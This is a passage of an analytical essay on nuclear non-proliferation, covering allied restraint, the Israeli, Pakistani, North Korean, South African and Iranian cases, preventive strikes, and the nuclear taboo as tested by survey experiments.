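South Koreans had been debating a bomb for some time, and a survey reported in The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) found nearly 77 percent of them in favor of developing one. In April 2023 the United States agreed to consult South Korea more on nuclear matters and to send strategic forces to the area more visibly, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. Anderson and colleagues see this as the United States having to offer more for the same restraint. It offered more again in November 2025, when the Trump administration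 backed South Korea's plans for nuclear-powered submarines and a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction. In 1975 Sneider had demanded that South Korea give up this kind of plant. President Lee Jae-myung opposes building nuclear weapons, but such plants would let a later president build them faster.

Japan has been able to extract plutonium since 1977, when US President Jimmy Carter let it run a plant that he would not have allowed in South Korea. Since the late 1960s its policy has been not to make, possess or host nuclear weapons. In December 2025 an official advising Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government on security told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government replied that its policy had not changed.

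In Europe the debate has focused more on finding another protector. Shortly before he won Germany's February 2025 election, Friedrich Merz called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection. Germany had renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunify. An introduction to a lecture by the historian Wolfgang Krieger described this renunciation as fundamental to the German state as long as the United States promised nuclear protection within NATO. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that his country should pursue opportunities related to nuclear weapons. President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending French protection, and in March 2026 he announced the arrangement with eight European partners, including Germany and Poland. Only the French president would decide whether to use the weapons.

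A French promise raises the old question of whether a president would risk Paris for Warsaw. France has more at stake in Europe than the United States does, which makes its promise easier to believe. But by most estimates it has only about 290 warheads, while Russia has thousands. A later French president could also withdraw the offer.

If the offer is credible, it should reduce German and Polish interest in a national bomb. It would also reduce American leverage, because an ally with a second protector has less to fear from losing the first. The United States can also make fewer economic threats than it once could. Anderson and colleagues report that it supplied only 4 of the 33 foreign-built power reactors whose construction began after 2000, while Russia and China supplied 19. South Korea, which once needed an American loan for Kori 2, now exports its own reactors.

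### Does giving in to pressure count as cooperation?

When an ally gives up a bomb program under pressure from its protector, both states are following their own interests. Whether this is cooperation depends partly on how the weaker state would have fared if the stronger one had left it alone. West Germany was almost certainly better off, because it got protection, a voice in nuclear planning and changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan got much less in return when the United States made it close its last plutonium plant, after their defense treaty had ended.

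Whether restraint lasts when the pressure eases also helps show how far a state chose it freely. West Germany signed the NPT when Washington had largely stopped pushing and has kept to it since, whereas South Korean and Taiwanese scientists went back to secret nuclear work. By this standard, West Germany's restraint came closest to what it would have chosen on its own, and Taiwan's was the most clearly imposed.

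Even the West German bargain depended on unequal power. The United States could offer protection because it was much stronger, and its threat to leave was persuasive because West Germany needed the alliance more. Rivals of equal strength lack this leverage over each other, and neither would trust the other to protect it. Ukraine did accept a security promise from Russia, the neighbor it most feared, but Russia broke it.

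## States that built the bomb anyway, and attacks on nuclear programs

Treaties, alliances and sanctions did not stop Israel, India, Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs before joining the NPT, and is the only country that has made its own nuclear weapons and then given them up.

### Three programs that Washington tolerated

Israel had a clear security motive. Its neighbors outnumbered it, it had fought them in 1948 and 1956, and no great power had promised to defend it. France supplied a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona. American scientists visited Dimona several times in the 1960s but saw only what Israel chose to show them. Israel probably had a usable device by 1967. In September 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding, which historians have pieced together from later memoranda. Israel would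 not test a bomb or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the NPT.

Nixon's officials had considered withholding fighter aircraft to make Israel sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Israel was useful against Egypt and Syria, which the Soviet Union armed, and Israel's supporters in Congress would have fought such a move. Israel's silence also made its arsenal easier to tolerate, since an undeclared bomb put less pressure on Egypt to build one or on Moscow to provide one.

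Pakistan's leaders decided to seek a bomb in January 1972, weeks after India defeated their army and helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh. The United States cut off aid over the program in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Congress waived the sanctions and approved $3.2 billion in aid over six years. A 1985 law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so until 1989. Bush refused in October 1990, more than a year and a half after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Pakistan's program had also advanced by then, which made certification harder, but American officials had known a good deal about it for years.

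India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions on both. It lifted most of them within two weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help again. India later got an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti's point that the United States put more pressing aims ahead of non-proliferation therefore holds after the Cold War too.

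### How North Korea left the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but their samples suggested that it had done so several times and might be hiding more. When the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect.

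In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann quotes Defense Secretary William Perry as later saying that the government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, a city of about ten million people, and Fuhrmann lists the likely military consequences among the reasons the United States held back.

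The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material.

The freeze kept the plutonium plant idle for eight years, but neither side did everything it had promised. The new reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology from Pakistan. American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterward. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days of the required three months' notice in 1993. It tested its first bomb on October 9, 2006.

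The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer cites the Agreed Framework as evidence that engagement contains nuclear programs better than isolation does (*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, 2011). The agreement did contain North Korea's plutonium program, but North Korea started buying uranium enrichment equipment while it was still receiving oil under the agreement. It may therefore have wanted to keep a way to the bomb whatever the United States delivered.

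Inspectors caught North Korea early, over a few grams of plutonium, but every government able to punish it feared a war or a North Korean collapse more than a North Korean bomb.

### Why South Africa dismantled its weapons

In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of South Africa's bombs, legalized the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela. Engineers melted down the bombs' uranium over the next year and a half, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991.

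The timing of South Africa's disarmament fits both a fading foreign threat and fear of what the ANC might inherit, because de Klerk was also starting negotiations that would probably end white rule. His government burned the program's records but kept the uranium, roughly 220 kilograms of it highly enriched, and placed it under international inspection. The ANC government took over this stock in 1994. If de Klerk's government had only wanted to keep the makings of a bomb from its successors, it would probably have sold or diluted the uranium.

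The bombs were probably easy to give up because the threat had faded, and the coming change of government gave de Klerk a reason to hurry. He also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Safety and trade are national interests, but keeping the bombs from the party that most South Africans were about to elect is not, because it served a minority's concern about the majority.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it end the program by attacking a key nuclear plant. Washington did not take up the proposal, according to Fuhrmann.

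### When does a preventive attack pay?

A preventive attack is meant to stop a danger that may arise later, such as a rival's first bomb. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if its enemy gets the bomb and 15 units from attacking, including the harm from retaliation and lost allies. Attacking is in the government's interest if it lowers the chance of an enemy bomb by more than 15 percentage points.

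That chance depends on whether the enemy tries to build a bomb and whether it succeeds. Suppose an attack halves the chance of success from 80 to 40 percent:

| Chance that the enemy tries | Chance of a bomb without an attack | Chance of a bomb after an attack | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, whether or not it is attacked | 40% | 20% | Yes |
| 50%, rising to 90% if attacked | 40% | 36% | No |
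| 100%, whether or not it is attacked | 80% | 40% | Yes |

Attacks are therefore least effective against governments that have not decided whether to build a bomb. Bombing may destroy half of what such a government needs to build one and also convince it that it needs a deterrent.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that works on a bomb while a rival watches with imperfect intelligence. If the two cannot make a deal, the rival waits until the bomb seems imminent, because an attack would bring losses and the program may stall anyway. The program may then succeed before the rival notices, or the rival may attack a program that has made much less progress than it feared. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a mistake of the second kind, since Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons program.

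Such attacks are rare, but governments have considered many more than they have carried out. Fuhrmann reports that Egypt planned to destroy Dimona in 1967, that President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program, and that Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Every country without nuclear weapons whose program came under attack was a non-democracy.

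Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compared attacks between 1941 and 2000 with cases where governments seriously considered attacking. Governments were more likely to attack when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally stop them, though it seems to have mattered in some cases. Indian officials worried that the world would condemn a raid on Kahuta, and the risk to Seoul weighed heavily in 1994.

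### Osirak and al-Kibar

Advocates of preventive attack usually cite Israel's raid on Iraq. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three to five bombs. A later Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years.

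Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the attack on the Osiraq reactor substantially delayed Iraq's nuclear program. Israel estimated that the reactor could have made about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, while France estimated 4, Iraq 2 and the CIA 1. Iraq would have needed about a year to make enough for a bomb at the Israeli figure, and about eight years at the CIA's.

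Even that assumes that nobody noticed the diversion. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians on site every day. The reactor would also have used up fuel unusually fast, and France supplied the fuel. Reiter concludes that France would have found out and cut Iraq off.

Iraq had begun to consider nuclear weapons by 1971, and Reiter writes that Hussein told his scientists in 1979 to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses later Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no real weapons program until the raid triggered one. In her account, the reactor was meant to give Iraq experience. After losing it, Iraq had to take a slower, harder technical route, but it worked in secret and with much more determination. Ten years later it was on the threshold of a bomb.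 The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Iraq wanted before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, but both think the raid probably made Iraq more committed to building nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein might have expanded the program anyway, since he was at war with Iran and feared Israel's arsenal. The raid did remove one possible source of plutonium. It also falsely reassured other governments that the problem was over, as Braut-Hegghammer warns such attacks can.

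Syria is a better case for advocates of such attacks. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but he feared "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Few leaders condemned the raid, and Syria bulldozed the ruins and never rebuilt the reactor. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State group later seized the surrounding area.

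*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that later events in Iraq and Syria delayed their nuclear programs much longer than the bombing alone would have. That is true, but those events were an American-led war in Iraq and a civil war in Syria, and a government planning a strike cannot count on either. The institute also warns that Israel's enemies have learned from the two raids and become harder to attack.

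Braut-Hegghammer explains the different results partly by how advanced each program was. A state with only one imported reactor may find rebuilding too expensive, and foreign suppliers may refuse to help again. A state that knows how to make its own nuclear material can rebuild faster, and its scientists and officials have more reason to do so.

Of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, American bombers left some Iraqi facilities untouched because nobody outside Iraq knew about them. The most successful strikes came long before the target country was close to a bomb, which is also when a strike is hardest to justify.

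### What happened to governments without the bomb

Libya gave up its nuclear program without being attacked. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to hand over his nuclear equipment, much of it still in crates, in return for better relations with the United States and Britain. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against him, and rebels killed him that October. Saddam Hussein, who had lost his nuclear program after 1991, was overthrown in 2003, while the Kim family still rules North Korea, which kept its program.

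North Korea's government said in 2011 that the West had tricked Libya into disarming, and in 2016 that Hussein and Gaddafi had fallen because they gave up their nuclear programs.

The deaths of Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi cannot have caused North Korea's decision to leave the NPT, because it left two months before the invasion of Iraq and eight years before Gaddafi fell, though American threats against Iraq in 2002 may have contributed. North Korea had already gone 53 years without a major war before its first nuclear test, because it could devastate Seoul and had China as an ally. Libya had neither protection and was probably years from a working bomb in 2003, so Gaddafi might have faced an attack sooner if he had kept his centrifuges.

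But other governments can learn from the comparison without settling these questions. Like the broken promises to Ukraine, it gives leaders a reason to doubt what they are offered for disarming, especially if they might later face a revolt.

### Iran, from agreement to war

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. Its secret enrichment work came to light in 2002, and from 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Iran accepted closer inspection and agreed to cap enrichment at 3.67 percent and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for 15 years. In return, the other governments lifted many sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

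President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, although Iran was complying (Arms Control Association, *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations*, 2026). Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

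The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium on June 13, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten of the IAEA's "significant quantities". In March 2025, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran was therefore technically close to a bomb but apparently had not decided whether to build one. Braut-Hegghammer had warned in 2011 that attacking such a state could lead it to acquire a weapon sooner.

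Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the 12 days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the IAEA on June 12, and inspectors were due there the day the attack began. They still do not know exactly where it is, whether it survived or whether it contains nuclear material.

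In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (January 2012) predicted that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because peacetime strikes usually follow a history of war between the two states. Israel and Iran began to fit that pattern in 2024, when they fired missiles directly at each other. Fuhrmann and Kreps also expected an attack to do limited good, since Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden some and had the scientists to rebuild. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group that calls the strikes on Iran's nuclear program illegal, accepts that they set the program back and stopped enrichment to near weapons grade, but says key materials and technologies survived.

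Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June attacks, and UN sanctions returned later in 2025. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, while Washington and Tehran were negotiating over Iran's nuclear program. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) dates the ceasefire to April 8 and a memorandum on ending the war to June 18. The memorandum gave the two sides until August 17 to reach a nuclear agreement, but they did not reach one. The war killed thousands of people but did not fundamentally change the state of the program, according to the Arms Control Association.

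On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations, with Russia, China and Niger opposed (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China can veto any Security Council action. Iran replied that strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible and that it would accept inspections only as part of a wider agreement.

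Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in mid-September but had not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes a November 13 IAEA report of "regular vehicular activity" at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where Iran is believed to store its most highly enriched uranium. The day before, Trump had said the United States did not need a deal. On December 5 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks could resume if Washington was serious. The strait was still closed, and the United States was blockading Iran by sea.

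Iran was still an NPT member in early December 2026, though many of its politicians wanted to leave. In September a member of parliament filed an urgent proposal for withdrawal. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal, as Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reported. Ardestani thought Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing withdrawal earlier would harm the country without protecting it. In November members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, joined the calls to reconsider membership, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026).

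Iran's leaders had long cited a religious ruling by Ayatollah Ali Khamenei as proof that they would not build a bomb. On December 7, Foreign Minister Araghchi said the ban no longer existed (Sputnik Brasil, *Irã não tem mais decreto religioso que proíba armas nucleares, afirma chanceler*, 2026).

### Did force uphold the regime or undermine it?

Supporters of the attacks can point out that Iran does not have a bomb. In early June 2025 it was adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent every month, and by the end of June it had lost most of its known enrichment capacity. Russia and China can block action by the Security Council, and if nobody else acts, the NPT binds only governments that want to obey it. Trump said in November 2026 that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". Other governments considering enriching uranium to 60 percent now have to expect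 that someone may bomb them for it.

Critics reply that the attacks on Iran punished it for staying in the NPT. Many of the nuclear sites that states have attacked, including Osirak and Iran's main enrichment plants, were under IAEA inspection. Israel has its own bomb and never joined the NPT, and the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it. North Korea withdrew from the NPT, tested a weapon and has not been attacked.

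The attacks also made inspection harder to accept. Inspectors' reports show where a country keeps its uranium, which an attacker needs to know. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites, and asked the agency to protect confidential information. Iran may be using this as an excuse to hide its uranium, but Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control predicts that even an honest government would refuse inspections that exposed it to attack.

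Both readings could be right, but about different countries. A government that has not started a program, and whose rivals watch it closely, has reason not to start, because it has seen that it could be bombed long before it had a weapon. Iran has already been bombed twice. It may still have enough uranium for about ten bombs, and no inspector has seen that uranium since June 2025. Iran risks another attack whether or not it builds a bomb, so the threat of attack gives it less reason to hold back than it did before.

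The political damage from the war may also make American threats less believable. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November elections, and the Arms Control Association expects opposition from both parties if Trump escalates again. Israel might still attack alone, as it did at first in June 2025. But restraint that depends on repeated bombing lasts only while some country is willing to continue and can locate the targets.

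## Norms against nuclear use and against conquest

Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why nuclear-armed states have not used nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. The United States did not use them in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War. Britain did not use them in the Falklands War, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq may even have counted on this restraint when they attacked the forces of nuclear-armed states.

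Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that governments have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because of a taboo, a shared moral belief that using them is wrong or unthinkable, whatever the military advantage. She thinks that without this taboo, some government would probably have used the bomb again during the Cold War, but she does not claim that it explains most cases of non-use.

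### How a taboo could restrain a president

A taboo can make a nuclear strike more politically damaging, or it can rule the strike out altogether. Suppose a president gives a nuclear strike a military value of 30 and a conventional campaign 20. If the president expects outrage from allies and voters to do 15 worth of damage, the strike's net value falls to 15 and the conventional campaign is the better choice. If the war then goes so badly that the strike's military value rises to 50, its net value is 35 and the president will order it despite the outrage. A president who thinks a nuclear strike is simply wrong never makes this comparison, and so would not order one however badly the war went.

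A president who refrains from a nuclear strike for fear of losing allies is acting on national self-interest, even if he sees nothing wrong with the strike. But the allies would be outraged only because many people do think it wrong, so his self-interested reason for restraint depends on other people's moral beliefs.

Tannenwald looked for both effects in records of American decisions. She reasoned that if only military considerations had mattered, officials would have discussed targets, stockpiles and escalation, but not whether using the bomb was right. In 1945 hardly anyone in power raised that question, and 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

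### Korea

In the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave President Truman several military reasons not to use atomic bombs. The United States had few bombs and might need them in Europe. Korea offered few useful targets, and an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Officials also worried about foreign opinion. One at the State Department warned that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so using it would cause far more anger than conventional bombing with the same results. When Truman let slip at a press conference that the bomb was under consideration, Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

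Truman seems to have had moral objections too. He later wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. But he did not rule out nuclear weapons. In April 1951 his new commander in Korea, General Matthew Ridgway, received authority to launch an atomic strike if China made a major air attack from outside Korea.

The military and moral reasons for not using the bomb in Korea are hard to separate. Officers tended to find good targets there if they favored using the bomb and none if they opposed it. In March 1951 a research team reported that there were many large targets but almost no troops trained for nuclear warfare. Tannenwald thinks Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed that training, so a moral reason had led to a military one. Military doubts could also have prompted moral arguments, since an officer who doubted that the bomb would work had good reason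 to mention public opinion as well.

President Eisenhower wanted to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Seven times in the spring of 1953, his National Security Council discussed using it in Korea. He agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" around it "would have to be destroyed". Dulles complained that world opinion was stopping the United States from using weapons on which it spent vast sums. Both men were speaking privately to colleagues and had no reason to invent a constraint they resented, so their remarks are strong evidence that they felt constrained.

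It is weaker evidence that the constraint would have held. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the armistice talks failed. China accepted terms a few weeks later, for reasons of its own, so nobody found out whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

### Vietnam

The United States lost a long war in Vietnam to a country with no nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser early in the war, later wrote that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought using them was morally wrong. McNamara said he had privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy was to threaten first use.

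The United States also had a good military reason for restraint, because a nuclear attack on North Vietnam might have brought China into the war. But the military chiefs thought this was less likely than their civilian superiors did. Under Secretary of State George Ball gave Johnson a political reason, warning that other countries would accuse the United States of using nuclear weapons only on people who were not white.

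In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, described some hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. One would use a small nuclear explosion above the battlefield to propel conventional munitions, so the troops below would feel only conventional effects. The planners were unanimously opposed. Cohen concluded that they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever its effects and wherever it happened.

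Someone who cared only about suffering would have judged Cohen's weapon by its effects. But the planners could also have had a self-interested reason, because "no nuclear explosions" is a much clearer rule than "only small ones", and a country with many cities to lose benefits from a clear rule. Schelling had made this argument about limited war a few years earlier.

President Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, prepared a plan called Duck Hook for massive attacks on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon canceled it after huge antiwar protests that October. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, apparently opposed using nuclear weapons mainly because Nixon might lose the 1972 election as a result, which was a concern for the president's own interest rather than the nation's.

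### The Gulf War and after

Nuclear weapons would have been unusually effective against Iraq in 1991, when its army was massed in the desert and many of its key sites were underground. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defense secretary that "we're not going to let that genie loose". John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said of nuclear strikes, "we just don't do things like that". President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones, though his government let Iraq think he might.

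The war was an easy test, however, because the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that it had such good conventional weapons partly because its leaders had spent decades avoiding nuclear ones. The same may be true of the 30,000-pound conventional bombs that the United States dropped on Iran's buried enrichment plants in June 2025. Engineers had designed them for the kind of target that once seemed to require a nuclear weapon.

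Tannenwald also warns that the taboo can make other kinds of destruction look more acceptable. American bombing wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems in 1991, and large numbers of civilians later died of disease and lack of clean water, food and medical care. The outcry was much smaller than one would expect after a nuclear strike, even one that killed only soldiers.

### Taboo or tradition?

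In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul says he thinks "taboo" is too strong a word, because nuclear-armed states make detailed plans for nuclear war and mostly refuse to promise not to strike first. He instead describes a tradition, an expectation that grew out of repeated restraint. In his account, leaders keep to it mainly because breaking it would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow.

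Eisenhower and Nixon fit Paul's account of a tradition of non-use better, since both treated opposition to the bomb as a drawback of using it. McNamara and Rusk fit Tannenwald's account of a nuclear taboo. The difference between a tradition and a taboo matters most in a desperate war, because leaders can abandon a tradition when the stakes are high enough.

In autumn 2022, as Russian troops retreated in Ukraine, President Putin hinted that he might use nuclear weapons. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats, and Russia badly needed Chinese trade, so Paul's theory would predict restraint. But the United States had also warned Russia of catastrophic consequences, and a few small nuclear weapons might have done little against Ukraine's dispersed army, so Putin had enough reasons to hold back even without a taboo.

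### What Americans say they would support

If presidents refrain from using nuclear weapons because they fear the public's reaction, their restraint depends partly on what the public would accept. To test public attitudes, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave a national sample of American adults a mock news story in *Atomic Aversion*. In the story, the terrorist group al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied only how likely each attack was to succeed.

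When a nuclear and a conventional strike were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. The researchers concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judge them mostly by their military usefulness.

In July 2015 Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave a representative sample of Americans a choice like Truman's in 1945. In their story, Iran sinks to a surprise attack on an American aircraft carrier that kills 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, loses 10,000 soldiers and gets stuck. The president can march on Tehran, at a cost of 20,000 American lives, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the bombing. The National Interest's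 *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) gives the results:

| Alternative to the ground war | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear strike that kills 2 million civilians | 47.7% |

About 59 percent said they would approve of either nuclear strike if the president ordered it, including some who would not have chosen it themselves.

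The first two rows describe the same number of deaths, so the word "nuclear" accounts for the gap of about 11 points. Most respondents were still willing to kill civilians by either method. Raising the death toll twentyfold reduced support by only another 8 points.

A 2026 study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, reused the Iran story with 2,957 Americans and varied the number of American soldiers expected to die in the ground war from 100 to 40,000. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of expected deaths, though even 100 produced significant support. It also depended on how the choice was framed. Support was higher for a strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than for one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. Some people who were appalled by a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians came to accept it as a lesser evil when they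 saw it next to one that would kill 2 million. These shifts suggest that the taboo against nuclear use is not firm. The respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, however, so the study is better evidence of what changes people's minds than of how many Americans would support a strike.

Foreign opinion may be less of an obstacle to nuclear use than presidents have assumed. Writing in Lawfare, Schwartz (2024) notes that NSC-68, a central American strategy paper of 1950, predicted that most Americans would rally behind a nuclear war but that more people in other countries would think it unjust. In survey experiments he describes from the United States and India, respondents supported nuclear strikes by allied or partner countries as much as strikes by their own. Between 37 and 54 percent approved even when a foreign country used the weapon. None of the imagined targets could retaliate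 with nuclear weapons, and approval might be lower if they could.

### Do surveys tell us what leaders would do?

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these experiments remove the real political stakes. A respondent has a few minutes, one news story and no responsibility for the result, while a president would also hear from generals, lawyers and foreign leaders, some of whom would argue against a strike. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran study and reminded some respondents of the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians in war. According to *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians* (2019), an ironically titled blog post, the reminder reversed the result on saturation bombing. This finding concerns the killing of civilians in general, so it supports a norm against bombing cities more directly than a taboo on nuclear weapons.

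Researchers can also study leaders through war games played by experienced officials. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of American games from the Cold War and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. The players knew it was a game, but they had more expertise than survey respondents and faced opponents who reacted to their moves. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that survey researchers sort motives into "rational" and "moral" and so miss other routes to restraint. For example, neither label fits an official like Eisenhower well, because he had no moral objection to using nuclear weapons but worried about people who did.

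The surveys are therefore weak evidence of what a president believes, but they are relevant to what the public would tolerate. Nixon abandoned a "knockout blow" because he expected an uproar at home and abroad. A president who had read these studies might expect a weaker reaction. Approval of a hypothetical strike could collapse once people saw pictures of the victims of a real one, but that would be too late to prevent it.

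### Who benefits from the taboo?

The events of the 1950s do not fit the opposing view, which Tannenwald describes in a later article, that any tradition of non-use simply reflects the interests of the strongest nuclear powers. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than any other country, feared that its conventional forces were weak, and tried to break down the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Peace movements and governments without nuclear weapons did much more than the United States to build the taboo. The taboo helps those governments most because they have no other protection against a nuclear attack.

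The nuclear taboo became more convenient for the United States after the Cold War, when it had the best conventional forces in the world and so gained if other states left nuclear weapons unused. American leaders had already shown restraint for many years by then, so self-interest may have helped to preserve the norm without having created it.

### The norm against conquest

Most states without nuclear weapons do not constantly fear nuclear blackmail. One reason may be that their neighbors rarely try to conquer them by any means. A government that does not expect an invasion also has less need for a nuclear weapon of its own.

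The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids members to use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authority. Conquest became less common afterward. The political scientist Mark Zacher found in 2001 that about 80 percent of wars over territory between 1648 and 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30 percent since. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts 66 states that lost their independence between 1816 and 2000, 50 of them by force and nearly all before the end of 1945, even though the number of states that could be conquered has more than tripled since then.

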